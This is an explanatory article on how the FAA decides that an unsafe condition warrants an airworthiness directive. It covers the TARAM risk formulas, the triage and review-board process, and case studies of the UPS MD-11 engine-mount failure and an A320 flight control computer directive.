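# Unsafe condition determinations and quantitative risk thresholds in continued airworthiness

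## What an unsafe condition is and who finds it

Continued airworthiness is the work of keeping aircraft safe after they enter service. A government authority approves an airliner's design based on analysis and tests before it carries passengers, but parts still fail later in ways no one foresaw. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, decides whether a failure is isolated or a danger to every airplane of the same design. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a product, and finds that others of the same design are likely to have it or develop it, it issues an airworthiness directive (AD), a legally binding rule that requires operators to correct the condition.

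To help decide whether a condition on a large airplane is unsafe, FAA engineers estimate how many people it would kill if it stayed in the fleet. They use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which dates from 2011. The regulation under which the FAA acts contains no numerical threshold, however, and much of the subject concerns how the calculation relates to the legal finding.

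### Who approves a design and who watches it

The maker of a new transport category airplane (a class that includes airliners and larger business jets) must show the FAA that the design meets the airworthiness standards in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. If the FAA agrees, it issues a type certificate for the design. Each airplane built then gets its own airworthiness certificate if it matches the design and is fit to fly, so a mistake in the design is present in every airplane.

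The design approval holder, the company that holds the type certificate, still has duties after it sells an airplane. According to the FAA's public page *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the holder must notify the FAA when it learns of a failure, malfunction or defect in something it made, develop design changes that correct an unsafe condition, and build the correction into new airplanes. Under *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), the FAA's internal order on handling in-service problems, the agency must develop a fix itself if the holder is unwilling or unable to produce one or has gone out of business. Some holders also have agreements to do the risk calculation for the FAA, and an FAA engineer then reviews it. This review is important because the holder, though it usually knows the design best, also bears part of the cost of an adverse finding.

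Airlines and other operators fly and maintain the airplanes, report certain failures to the FAA, and must carry out every AD that applies to their fleet. One FAA division oversees airliners in commercial service, and another covers most other aircraft, including business jets. Inspectors from a separate FAA service oversee the airlines' maintenance. An internal review board reviews the evidence on each serious problem and recommends what to do. For airplanes designed abroad, the authority of the country of design normally makes the first determination, and the FAA follows with its own AD.

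The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents to determine their causes and issues safety recommendations, but it cannot order an airline to change a part. The FAA decides whether a recommendation becomes an AD.

### The two findings

Under section 39.5 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive (AD) when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is "likely to exist or develop" in others of the same type design (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*, 2002). A product here means an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance.

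Part 39 sets no numerical threshold for either finding, and it does not define "unsafe" or specify how probable "likely" is. The glossary in a draft revision of the FAA's 2011 *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* defines safety as the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, so the meaning of "unsafe" depends mostly on what counts as "unacceptable".

Administrative law constrains the finding. Anyone harmed by an AD can challenge it in court, and in a draft revision of its *Airworthiness Directives Manual* the FAA tells staff that a judge would ask whether the record supports the facts behind the rule, whether the policy conclusions are reasonable, and how well the agency explained itself. The FAA therefore needs evidence and reasons, but it can act on one cracked fitting before anyone has worked out a failure rate. That freedom also means that two competent engineers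 can disagree about the same evidence, with nothing in the regulation to settle the matter.

A finding has serious legal consequences, because an operator that ignores the resulting AD breaks the law each time it flies the airplane. The AD still applies even if someone has modified or repaired the affected area. An operator may propose a different fix or deadline, but it must show that its proposal provides an acceptable level of safety and get FAA approval.

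### Three routes to a directive

Most ADs begin as a notice of proposed rulemaking. The FAA publishes the proposed correction in the Federal Register, takes comments from airlines, manufacturers and the public, responds to them, and issues a final rule. Transportation Department policy calls for a comment period of at least 30 days. If the FAA hasn't issued the final rule within 16 months after comments close, it may have to publish a supplemental notice first.

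Federal law lets an agency skip prior notice for good cause. For ADs, the usual cause is that notice would be impracticable because people would be at risk in the meantime. The FAA then publishes an immediately adopted rule, which is a final rule with a request for comments afterwards. The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* gives a working test, which is that the agency can justify this route if operators must complete the fix in less than 60 days. In the draft manual, the FAA warns staff not to shorten a deadline artificially to pass the test or use the route to clear a backlog. It also requires them to justify each action separately, so it can order an urgent inspection immediately while the redesign that will end the problem goes through public comment.

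An emergency AD is faster still because the FAA sends it directly to known owners and operators, and it takes effect when they receive it. According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, it binds only those who receive it, so the agency publishes an identical text in the Federal Register, normally within 30 days, to bind everyone else. The texts have to match because otherwise two groups of operators would be making different repairs for the same danger, and one repair would look inadequate.

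### The certification target

An unsafe condition concerns the harm a product is likely to do to people, while a breach of the certification rules means that a design or a particular airplane does not meet a written standard. The two often occur together, and they are easy to confuse because the best-known certification standard, unlike section 39.5, has a number associated with it.

Section 25.1309 covers the airplane's systems, such as its flight controls and electrical power. A catastrophic failure, roughly one that would destroy the airplane and kill most of those on board, has to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than about one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this figure as following from the objective that all systems together should cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷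 per hour). If a large aircraft has 100 separate failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and the allowance is split equally among them, each gets 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both the figure of 100 and the equal split are simplifications.

No manufacturer can test for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so the figure is a prediction calculated from the failure rates of components and how those failures combine. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B* covers the calculation.

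The FAA's draft handbook forbids engineers to use TARAM to validate or invalidate an earlier certification under part 25, so they may not use it to check such predictions once a fleet has flown for some years. The paragraph containing this rule gives no reason for it, but the rest of the handbook gives some.

Certification and in-service risk analyses use different inputs. Certification analysts often choose conservative values, while an engineer using TARAM must give a best estimate without added conservatism, because an inflated estimate could divert limited FAA resources to a danger that does not exist. The FAA also says that the failure rates, exposure times and depth of analysis in certification data "may vary drastically" from those an in-service study needs. If the two calculations disagree, the different assumptions may be the entire reason.

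The two methods also measure different quantities, as two invented fleets show. In the first, 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure that exactly meets the certification target would be expected 0.09 times. If it killed all 150 people on board, the expected toll would be 13.5 deaths, well above the three that the FAA uses as its in-service guideline for airplanes of that size. In the second, 20 airplanes of the same size have ten years left at the same annual hours, or 600,000 hours in all, and the failure is ten times as frequent as the target allows. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths, below the guideline, and the risk per hour to any one passenger is below its guideline too. The first design meets the certification target and the second does not, yet the first fleet has the higher fleet risk under TARAM. Both results are correct, because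 certification limits the rate of each failure, while fleet risk adds up the expected harm over all the flying still to come.

Many in-service problems never had a one-in-a-billion figure to check. The main example is fatigue cracks, which part 25 deals with through required inspections and limits on the life of parts.

Despite the prohibition, the 2023 order requires engineers to pass on what they learn about flight controls and pilots' responses to the staff who certify new designs, so that those staff can test their assumptions and correct them if necessary. Evidence from service can change how the FAA judges new designs, even though TARAM does not revisit the certification of existing ones.

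### The definition on three cases

Suppose a supplier ships cabin brackets with a different coating from the one on the approved drawing, and tests show that they are just as strong and no more likely to burn or corrode. Airplanes with these brackets do not match their type design, but they endanger nobody, so the FAA cannot make the first finding and has no ground for an AD. The operator still has a legal problem, because an airworthiness certificate requires conformity as well as safety. In *An Airworthiness Certificate Requires More Than Just A Safe Condition*, the aviation lawyer Greg Reigel (2011) writes that a safe and well-maintained aircraft is not necessarily airworthy. He draws this lesson from a decision by the NTSB, which also hears appeals in FAA enforcement cases. The case concerned a French helicopter built in 1959, whose type certificate called for a certification from the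 country of manufacture.

Conversely, an approved design can turn out to be dangerous. In November 2025, the left engine of a Boeing MD-11 came off during takeoff, along with the pylon that holds it to the wing. The FAA issued an emergency AD that barred further flight until operators had completed an approved inspection and any corrective action. Investigators were still looking for the cause at the time, as Airways reported in *FAA AD Grounds All Boeing MD-11, MD-11F Aircraft*, and the FAA did not have to decide whether the pylon had ever failed to comply with part 25. It soon extended the order to the older DC-10 and MD-10, whose pylons are similar in design, and found the same unsafe condition there, according to Flightradar24's *FAA expands emergency airworthiness directive to DC-10s*. The extension relied on the reasoning behind the second finding, that a danger found in one airplane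 can be expected in others that share the design.

An AD does not cancel the approval of a design. The draft manual tells staff to reject a common argument against issuing an AD, a manufacturer's assurance that every airplane already has the fix, because the unsafe design "remains approved" and nothing guarantees that a modification will stay on the airplane.

The last case is a defect on a single airplane, such as a wing spar weakened when a mechanic drills a hole in the wrong place. The airplane may be more dangerous than any MD-11, and it should not fly, but the second finding fails because no other airplane has the misplaced hole. The FAA tells its staff to correct such a problem by means other than an AD. If a faulty factory jig had misplaced the hole on forty airplanes, the FAA could write an AD for those serial numbers alone. Investigators therefore have to ask early which other airplanes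 the same cause has affected, which they can seldom learn from the first report of a failure.

### What the risk calculation decides

Before TARAM, the FAA had no formal method of this kind for transport airplanes, except for engines and auxiliary power units. According to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, its staff relied on engineering judgment and, loosely, on certification guidance. The calculation made their assessments more consistent. Under the same statement, the policy is one of several factors in a safety decision. It "does not, by itself, determine an unsafe condition", nor does it restrict the FAA's power to find one.

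The FAA can issue an AD without a finished risk analysis in at least two situations. In an emergency, it can issue the AD first and have the engineer finish the analysis later. For a few subjects, including fuel tank ignition and some programs for aging airplanes, higher-level policy requires an AD whatever the calculation shows, so the analysis is optional.

The calculated risk does not determine whether a condition is unsafe, but it is usually the starting point for the debate. In the draft handbook, the FAA also writes that risk should be the primary consideration, and it expects recommendations to depart from the guidelines only in rare situations. An engineer who wants to go against the result has to persuade the review board, and the minutes record the board's decision.

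A safety claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some level or that it will not cause a given harm. The one-in-a-billion figure is a safety claim made before the airplane carries any passengers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the same kind of claim before release, and their systems later have incidents. People who write AI safety claims might study the FAA's system because the FAA has had to decide, with lives at stake, how much a few events should change a judgment about a product already in wide use.

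## From a service report to the review board

The FAA can find an unsafe condition only after someone reports a failure. Airlines must report failures under section 121.703 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and manufacturers must do so under section 21.3. FAA engineers sort the reports, calculate the risk of the problems that look dangerous, and take the serious cases to a review board. Few reports get that far, so a sorting mistake can keep engineers from calculating the risk of a dangerous problem.

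### What operators and manufacturers must report

An airline must send the FAA a service difficulty report when it finds certain failures, malfunctions or defects. The list in LegalFix's *§ 121.703* includes fires in flight, false fire warnings, smoke or fumes in the cockpit or cabin, engine flameouts, and structural cracks and corrosion beyond the limits that the manufacturer or the FAA accepts. A catch-all clause covers any other defect that, in the airline's opinion, has endangered an airplane or may do so. Charter and commuter operators have a similar list in eCFR's *§ 135.415 Service difficulty reports*, and repair shops have their own reporting duty.

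The airline has 96 hours to file. That deadline is awkward for damage found during a long scheduled overhaul, when mechanics often find hidden cracks because they have opened up parts of the structure that nobody can see in daily operation. According to *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*, a notice from ARSA, a trade association of aircraft repair shops, the rule does not specifically deal with airplanes out of service for more than 72 hours, and the FAA issued guidance on them in 2012.

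Section 21.3 applies to anyone who holds a design approval, from the maker of a whole airplane to a company approved to make a single replacement part. As ARSA (2023) quotes the rule, the holder must report any failure in its product that "it determines has resulted in" a listed occurrence, and any defect that it determines could result in one. The list includes flight control failures that interfere with normal control of the aircraft, and significant defects in primary structure from causes such as fatigue.

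According to the text in ARSA (2023), the manufacturer must report a failure within 24 hours of determining that a reportable failure occurred. If its engineers study a broken part for two months and then decide that the failure is reportable, they still have 24 hours from that decision. If they decide that it is not, the deadline never applies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also exempts failures that the manufacturer determines came from improper maintenance or use, and failures that someone else has already reported to the FAA. Whether the FAA hears about a failure from the manufacturer therefore depends partly on the manufacturer's own judgment of what the failure means.

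Section 121.703 requires airlines to report to the FAA but not to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer may never learn that its part broke.

### Missing reports

These weaknesses are old. In a 1995 proposal to change the rules, the FAA described meetings with the industry about problems in the service difficulty program. It also cited a March 1991 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

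After a UPS cargo airplane crashed in November 2025, the NTSB looked for earlier failures of the engine-mount bearing that had broken, and found ten. Boeing had heard of seven of them and the FAA of four, but only two had reached both, according to *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), Aviation Week's account of the board's May 2026 hearing. The most recent, on a FedEx airplane in December 2022, had reached neither. Neither Boeing nor the FAA therefore had the full pattern. Ten failures of one part cannot give a general rate of missing reports, and investigators found these only because a crash led them to look.

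The FAA also has to cope with the reports that do arrive. Brian Knaup, who manages one of its operational safety branches, said that Boeing alone submits about 4,000 a year. Roughly half are classed as potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to an AD. That is one report in every 40 to 80, so the people who read them get used to reports that don't lead to an AD.

### Sorting the reports

FAA engineers sort reports under the Monitor Safety/Analyze Data (MSAD) order, issued on October 13, 2023. Change 1 to the order later revised the review board's membership and added instructions on uncertain calculations. The effective date is blank in the posted copy of Change 1.

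Engineers begin by collecting data. Besides the mandatory reports, they can use monthly summaries of flights interrupted by mechanical trouble, confidential reports that pilots and controllers send to NASA, and the NTSB's accident database. The FAA also lists the Aviation Herald, a news website that summarizes incidents. For small airplanes, it suggests sales advertisements, which give the hours an airframe has flown.

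The next step is triage, which the FAA calls a preliminary risk assessment. A senior engineer in the relevant discipline, or a group that includes one, asks whether each event shows an urgent unsafe condition, whether an existing AD deals with the hazard adequately, whether the event needs investigation, and whether the risk is negligible. More than one answer can be yes. The FAA prefers a group, so that a safety decision does not depend on one person. Reviewers also check for hazards that go beyond one design, such as a fault in a part that several manufacturers use, and for signs of a cyberattack, which they refer to specialists.

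If the risk is judged negligible, the event goes no further. It stays on file so that engineers can look for trends, and they may reopen it if new information suggests a higher risk. The FAA wants them to watch especially for repeated failures of the same part.

Engineers often triage reports using limited data or a written description, because they need to find the urgent cases quickly. But they have to judge how bad the consequences could be, and they may have little to go on beyond what the reporter chose to write.

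### The urgent route

When triage turns up an urgent unsafe condition, the FAA must immediately assign an engineer and call an emergency meeting of the review board. Managers brief their superiors up to executive level. If the decision is to act, the engineer starts an emergency AD or an immediately adopted rule, the two kinds of AD that skip prior public comment.

The engineer can finish the risk calculation once the directive is under way, but cannot skip it. An urgent directive often orders only an interim measure, such as an inspection, and the FAA then needs the result to judge how soon a permanent fix must follow.

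Since 2020, Congress has also required the FAA to send the findings of its risk analysis to the responsible congressional committees when a transport airplane accident kills someone and the agency expects to issue an AD for an unsafe condition in the design. The law covers types with 30 or more passenger seats and their cargo versions, which would include a cargo MD-11.

### The risk analysis and the two-thirds rule

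For an event that needs investigation but is not urgent, the assigned engineer identifies the harmful outcomes it could lead to and estimates the probability and severity of each. The engineer can leave out any outcome with a probability below 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion), which counts as not credible.

The main results are the total uncorrected fleet risk, which is the harm expected over the remaining life of the affected airplanes if nobody acts, and the uncorrected individual risk, which is the chance of harm per flight or flight hour. The engineer compares both with the FAA's risk guidelines. If either is above its guideline, the engineer must also work out how long the fleet could keep flying before exceeding the risk that the FAA tolerates while a fix is on the way.

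A hazard must go to the review board if its calculated risk is above two-thirds of a guideline. The fleet guideline is three expected deaths, so a condition with 2.1 expected deaths goes to the board even though it is within the guideline. If a condition has 1.9 expected deaths and the individual risk is also low, the engineer can close the case with a written rationale without sending it to the board.

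The FAA does not explain why it chose two-thirds, but the choice leaves a margin for error. An engineer who underestimates the risk by up to a third will still bring the board any hazard whose true risk is above the guideline. That margin is small, because an estimate based on a handful of events can easily be wrong by much more than a third. When uncertainty is high, the FAA also recommends that engineers test how much the result depends on their assumptions, particularly if the hazard is severe or above the two-thirds line.

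An issue can reach the board for reasons other than risk. The board must review every recommendation for an AD, however low the calculated risk. Engineers can also take an issue to the board without their managers' approval if a senior colleague supports them, so a manager who thinks a problem is trivial cannot easily keep it from the board.

### The review board

Before an engineer presents an analysis, someone who did not do it must check its assumptions, results and recommendations. The checker can be a technical advisor, a program manager or another risk specialist. The FAA also recommends that the people who present a case not be the ones who decide it. The order creates requirements only with the word "must", so a branch short of staff could let the same engineers do both.

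The manager of the responsible certification branch and a technical advisor chair the board. At least three other engineers attend, including one with experience of the hazard, along with people from flight test, from the group that evaluates how aircraft are flown and maintained, and from the office that oversees manufacturers. If the NTSB has an interest in the case, the FAA's liaison for accident investigation must also attend. The engineer presenting the case describes the hazard, its risk and its causes, and lists similar past incidents. The board can accept the recommendation, choose another action, or defer the matter while the engineer looks for more information.

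The board tries to reach consensus. If it can't, the chairs may call another meeting or escalate the question for a quick decision, and the branch manager has the final say. The same manager picks the branch's representatives on the board. The FAA set up the board partly to reduce the number of decisions that depend on one person, but one person can still decide a hard case. This does prevent a deadlocked board from leaving a dangerous fleet flying by default, and it makes clear who made the decision.

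That responsibility is clearest when the FAA accepts a high risk. If the calculated risk is above the guideline and the board decides to take no action, the branch manager must sign a memo affirming the decision and confirming acceptance of the risk. The memo stays with the minutes, where an accident investigator could later read it. No memo is required when the board takes no action on a hazard whose calculated risk is below the guideline, even if the calculation turns out to be badly wrong.

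Once the board has found a safety problem, engineers look for its causes. The FAA requires a structured analysis if the causes are unclear, an earlier fix failed, the system is complex, or the hazard has killed people or attracted wide public interest. Causes outside the design, such as a faulty maintenance practice, go to the office responsible for them. After the fix is in place, engineers must check service data to confirm it worked.

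### The A320-family flight control computers

In late 2025 an Airbus A320-family airliner had an in-flight upset, a sudden departure from the flight path its pilots intended. Within weeks the FAA issued an emergency AD on the elevator aileron computers, which control the surfaces that pitch the airplane's nose and roll its wings. It required operators to replace or modify every affected computer and prohibited them from installing affected ones on certain versions of the airplane. The FAA sent operators the directive before publishing it on January 5, 2026, effective the next day, according to the list of federal notices in ARSA's *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026).

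Since Airbus is a European manufacturer, the FAA was not the lead authority. When FAA engineers see an emergency in a foreign design, they must coordinate with the authority of the country of design, which may already be preparing its own directive, but they do not have to wait for it. If the FAA decides on technical grounds not to follow a foreign directive, it must justify that decision to the review board.

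One event was enough here because an upset in flight is itself dangerous, and a faulty flight control computer could clearly lead to a crash. The other airplanes with the affected computers were exposed to the same fault.

### The MD-11 engine mount

UPS Flight 2976, the MD-11 that lost its left engine and pylon, crashed on November 4, 2025, as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. The airplane reached a maximum of 29 feet by its radio altimeter and came down in an industrial area about 4,200 feet beyond the runway. The crash killed all three pilots and twelve people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later.

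The cause was in the rear attachment between pylon and wing, which has two metal lugs side by side. A steel bearing sits in holes through both lugs, and a bolt through the bearing connects them to the wing. The bearing's outer ring, or race, had a shallow grease groove around the inside. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started all the way around the edge of this groove. Fatigue accounted for about 75% of the fracture surface, and the rest failed from overload. A broken race can change how the two lugs share the load, and both lugs on Flight 2976 also had fatigue cracks. They fractured just after the nose came up for takeoff, when the tension on them was highest.

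Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's designer in 1997, first heard of a broken race in 2002. That airplane's forward lug was bent, and there was a 0.032-inch gap between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the bulkhead, which includes the lugs, at the next heavy maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that the company put the case through its safety review process.

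In August 2007 FedEx sent the FAA a service difficulty report about another broken race. Boeing approved the repair, but investigators found no evidence that it knew the original bearing had broken. A month later a repair company found a broken race and a cracked lug on another operator's MD-11, which had made only 6,058 flights. This time Boeing's internal safety board reviewed the case. According to Aviation Week, Boeing then told the FAA that the problem was "not a safety issue" because the bearing failure would not cause the lug joint to fail. Boeing said its analysis showed that a crack in a lug would barely grow. It also said that the remaining lug would hold if one failed, and that mechanics looked at the area every 30 months.

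Boeing nevertheless redesigned the bearing without the groove. In May 2008 it told operators about the new part in a service letter, which manufacturers generally use for information. A service bulletin would have signaled something more serious. The letter described one failure and did not mention the cracked lug. UPS read the letter and decided it did not need to do anything.

Three more reports arrived within nine months, and one again included a deformed lug. Boeing updated its letter in February 2011 to cover four failures on three airplanes. According to the NTSB, Boeing repeated in the new letter that a failure would not result in a "safety of flight condition". It recommended replacing worn-out bearings with the redesigned type, but did not prohibit operators from fitting the old type again. UPS came to the same conclusion as before.

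After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s, found broken races on three, and then retired the fleet. In early May 2026 the FAA allowed the model to fly again with new bearings and more frequent inspections.

The NTSB has held its hearing and released its documents on the case, but as of July 2026 it did not expect to publish its final report until late 2026 or possibly early 2027 (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*). The parties disagree about who should have acted. UPS never required the detailed bearing inspections that Boeing had recommended years earlier, and says this was because Boeing had wrongly told it that a failure would not endanger a flight. Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk.

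### Why the bearing reports looked minor

No bearing failure before the crash had caused an accident, and several were found only because a mechanic noticed a displaced piece of metal in a hangar. Engineers could see the danger only by predicting what a broken race would do to the lugs, and Boeing's 2007 prediction was wrong. Later reports looked like more examples of a problem Boeing had already judged harmless. Boeing filed the failure on a UPS airplane as an extension of the 2007 case, as its agreement with the FAA then allowed. Under today's process, each similar failure would open its own case, and a buildup of cases could prompt the FAA to start a review itself.

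The damage to the lugs was the evidence against Boeing's prediction, and it was the detail most often lost as information passed between organizations. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical advisor, testified that the actual lug crack of September 2007 had not entered the reporting process between Boeing and the FAA. With that information, she said, the determination "might very well have been different". Boeing had told the FAA about its analysis of how a lug crack would grow, but a reader could easily have assumed the crack was hypothetical. UPS managers said at the hearing that they too would have been more concerned if they had known about the lug damage.

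The classification of the parts may also have contributed. During development, the pylon's supplier classed the lugs, but not the bearings, as principal structural elements, which are parts whose failure could destroy the airplane. Someone who applies the reporting rule for significant structural defects to a broken bearing alone could reasonably conclude that it does not qualify. Nobody can now check Boeing's reasoning in the 2002 case, because the company no longer has its analysis. Scott Hirsch, a senior director at Boeing, said he could not explain the earlier decisions and that the same events would be reportable today.

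Boeing also relied on inspections, which turned out to be a weak safeguard. Under its 2011 guidance, mechanics checked whether the race protruded beyond the lugs, so they would notice a failure only after the race had broken apart and the pieces had moved. Cracks inside the bearing are hard to find without removing the engine. The three broken races in the UPS fleet show that the number of reports was a poor measure of the number of failures.

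The missing reports affected a later decision. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to let operators wait 29,260 flights instead of 19,900 before the first advanced inspection of the lugs and 103 other structural elements of the MD-11. Reviews of such requests consider reported in-service problems, and Boeing supported the new figure with a fatigue calculation from certification. The FAA approved the request, although a lug had already cracked on an airplane with less than a quarter as many flights.

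Engineers handle thousands of reports a year, most of them minor, and a rule strict enough to catch every report of a broken bearing would also catch many harmless ones. Yet the danger was foreseeable at the time. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for both the FAA and the NTSB, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the original manufacturer had called failures of the bearing race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 service bulletin.

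The FAA's main checks on a decision, such as the two-thirds rule, the independent check and the signed memo, apply only after triage has identified a potential hazard. A problem that the manufacturer has called harmless is unlikely to reach them. Three of the ten earlier failures occurred after June 2020, when MSAD had been in use for years, and one of them never reached the FAA.

The safe outcomes of the earlier failures could not have settled the question either. Suppose a broken race had a one-in-four chance of ending in the loss of an engine. Ten failures in a row would then pass without a loss about 6% of the time, assuming they were independent and equally far advanced when mechanics found them. If the chance were one in a hundred, that figure would be about 90%. The ten failures fit the lower chance better, but they were too few to rule out a chance of one in ten, which would have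 been an urgent danger in a part fitted across a whole fleet.

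## Calculating risk from a few events

To judge how dangerous a failure like the MD-11's broken bearing is, an engineer estimates how many more times it will happen, how often it will end in an accident, and what share of the people on board will die in such an accident. Under TARAM the engineer multiplies these three estimates, and most of the skill lies in deciding what to count.

### The 2011 handbook and its draft replacement

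The FAA issued the first TARAM handbook on November 4, 2011. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, later had a committee review the method. According to its report, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the FAA had started updating the method in 2015 but had not implemented any improvements. The agency also had only one expert on the method left, because the engineer who developed it had recently retired.

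In March 2025 the FAA published a draft revision of the 2011 handbook and asked for comments. In *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, a post for a trade association of aircraft parts makers, Dickstein (2025) expected the draft to influence how the agency judges risk in other work too, such as approving replacement parts. According to the FAA's accompanying policy statement, the new handbook would cancel the 2011 version. A copy from November 2025 still had "DRAFT" where the date should be, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2011 handbook apparently still applies.

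The draft and the 2011 handbook use the same basic formulas. In 2011, the FAA compared weighted events with its guideline whatever the airplane's size, but under the draft, engineers count expected deaths if an airplane carries 150 people or more. The draft also renames the injury ratio the "fatal injury ratio".

### Variables and formulas

The simplest analysis is for a part that is as likely to fail on its first flight as on its ten-thousandth. This analysis needs seven inputs.

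| Symbol | Variable | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| F | Frequency | How often the condition under study occurs, per flight hour or per flight |
| U | Utilization | Flight hours or flights per airplane per day |
| Σ | Number of airplanes | Airplanes that could have the condition during the period |
| T | Time | Length of the period, in days |
| CP | Conditional probability | Chance that the condition leads to the unsafe outcome |
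| FIR | Fatal injury ratio | Deaths in past outcomes of that kind, divided by the people on board |
| EO | Exposed occupants | Average number of places for passengers and crew |

The formulas are:

Fleet risk in weighted events = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR

Fleet risk in deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

Individual risk = F × CP × FIR

Exposure, the total hours the fleet will fly, is the product of utilization, the number of airplanes and time. Multiplying exposure by frequency gives the expected number of failures, and multiplying that by the conditional probability gives the expected number of accidents. The fatal injury ratio then weights each accident by the share of occupants killed, so an accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and an accident that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Multiplying this weighted total by the number of occupants gives the expected number of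 deaths.

Individual risk does not depend on the size of the fleet or its remaining life. A fault on five airplanes that are about to retire can have a tiny fleet risk and still expose each passenger to a risk the FAA would not accept.

The affected fleet usually means every airplane in the world with the same design. It includes airplanes not yet built if the manufacturer has no plan to change production. To estimate the exposure time, the engineer adds the remaining years of production to the average age at which such airplanes retire, and assumes 35 years if no better figure is available. Voluntary repairs reduce the exposure only if data show that operators have made them.

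When an engineer multiplies the number of airplanes by time, one must be an average and the other a total. If a manufacturer has 562 airplanes in service today and the last one will retire in 33 years, multiplying 562 by 33 years would count flights by airplanes that had already retired. The engineer instead uses the average number in service over the 33 years.

The FAA's staff calculate fatal injury ratios from the accident record, including accidents that everyone survived. Runway overruns often kill nobody, which lowers the ratio for the whole class. The staff also count deaths on the ground but divide only by the number of people on board. The National Academies pointed out that the result can therefore be greater than one, which is impossible for a probability. The Louisville crash killed 15 people with three on board, so taken alone it would have a ratio of 5. Because the ratio already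 covers people on the ground, the engineer leaves them out of the exposed occupants.

The engineer uses the airplane's capacity rather than its usual occupancy, because occupancy figures are hard to get and change over time. If a failure threatens only part of the cabin, the FAA has engineers use one ratio for fleet risk and another for individual risk. Suppose a failure always kills one person on an airplane that carries 100. The fleet risk ratio is 1.0, with one exposed occupant. The individual risk ratio is 0.01, because any one passenger has a one-in-100 chance of sitting in the affected place.

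Some failures go unnoticed and persist from flight to flight, so the engineer raises the frequency to account for them. In the draft's simplified formula, the effective frequency is F × [1 + (L ÷ 2) ÷ D], where F is the rate at which the part fails, L is the longest time the failure can stay hidden, and D is the average flight length. If mechanics check a backup valve every 100 flight hours and each flight lasts two hours, the effective frequency is 26 times the rate at which the valve breaks.

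Individual risk is normally an average over all flights, which can hide a few much more dangerous ones, such as those made with a broken backup. The engineer calculates a separate figure for such flights if at least ten are likely to happen. Suppose two independent faults each affect one flight in 1,000, so that both are present on about one flight in a million. A fleet with 20 million flights ahead would have about 20 flights with both faults, and a fleet with five million would have about five, so the engineer would calculate the separate figure only for the larger fleet. The rule stops engineers from basing a finding on a combination that will probably never occur. It also means that the official risk for passengers facing the same danger can differ with the size of the fleet.

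### Choosing the condition and the outcome

An analysis begins with a causal chain, the sequence of events by which a failure could become an accident. The chain starts with the condition under study, usually whatever the airline or manufacturer reported. The engineer may start from a later event in the chain if there are better data on it, but has to record how that event relates to the reported problem.

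The unsafe outcome, at the other end, has to be an actual event, such as an uncontrolled crash or a runway overrun. In the draft, the FAA forbids engineers to use abstract certification categories such as "catastrophic" or "hazardous" as the outcome, or an intermediate event that only "could, may, or might" lead to harm. Accident records show what share of people die in runway overruns, but they have no such figure for "hazardous" events.

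In the MD-11 case, the condition could have been defined as a broken bearing race and the outcome as a crash after the loss of an engine. Boeing's 2007 judgment that a broken race would not make the lugs fail amounted to putting the probability of that outcome, given a broken race, close to zero.

If several events in the chain have known ratios, the engineer uses the ratio for the event closest to the condition under study. Suppose a landing gear strut breaks. The gear may collapse, and the airplane may then leave the runway or catch fire. The FAA's record of how many people die when landing gear collapses already includes deaths from whatever happens next, so the engineer needs only the chance that a broken strut leads to a collapse.

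This choice makes it easy to count the same probability twice. Suppose that 1% of the people on board have died in past gear collapses, and that a fire followed one collapse in ten. If an engineer multiplies the 1% by one in ten to account for fire, the calculated risk will be ten times too low, because the 1% already includes the collapses without fire. The engineer can make the same error with the frequency by counting only the failures that caused damage and then multiplying by the chance of damage.

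If one condition can lead to several outcomes, the engineer works out the fleet risk of each and adds them. For individual risk, the draft instead averages the risks of the outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, which looks like a mistake. Suppose outcome A happens 10% of the time and has an individual risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour, while outcome B happens 25% of the time and has a risk of 10⁻⁸. A passenger can die in either way, so the total risk should be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The draft's formula gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is lower than the risk from A alone, so identifying a second fatal outcome can reduce the calculated risk.

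Some conditions make accidents worse without causing them. A jammed emergency exit, for example, harms people only when they need it to get out. The engineer then counts only the extra deaths, leaving out people who would have died even if the exit had opened.

If the condition has already caused accidents, the engineer can skip most of the chain and divide the number of accidents by the fleet's flight hours to get the accident rate. If it has caused none, the engineer has to estimate the probability of each step. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if each one is the chance of that step given that every earlier step has happened. Suppose each of two fuel pumps fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on one flight in a million. If half of all pump failures come from contaminated fuel that disables both pumps, both fail on one flight in 2,000, which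 is 500 times as often.

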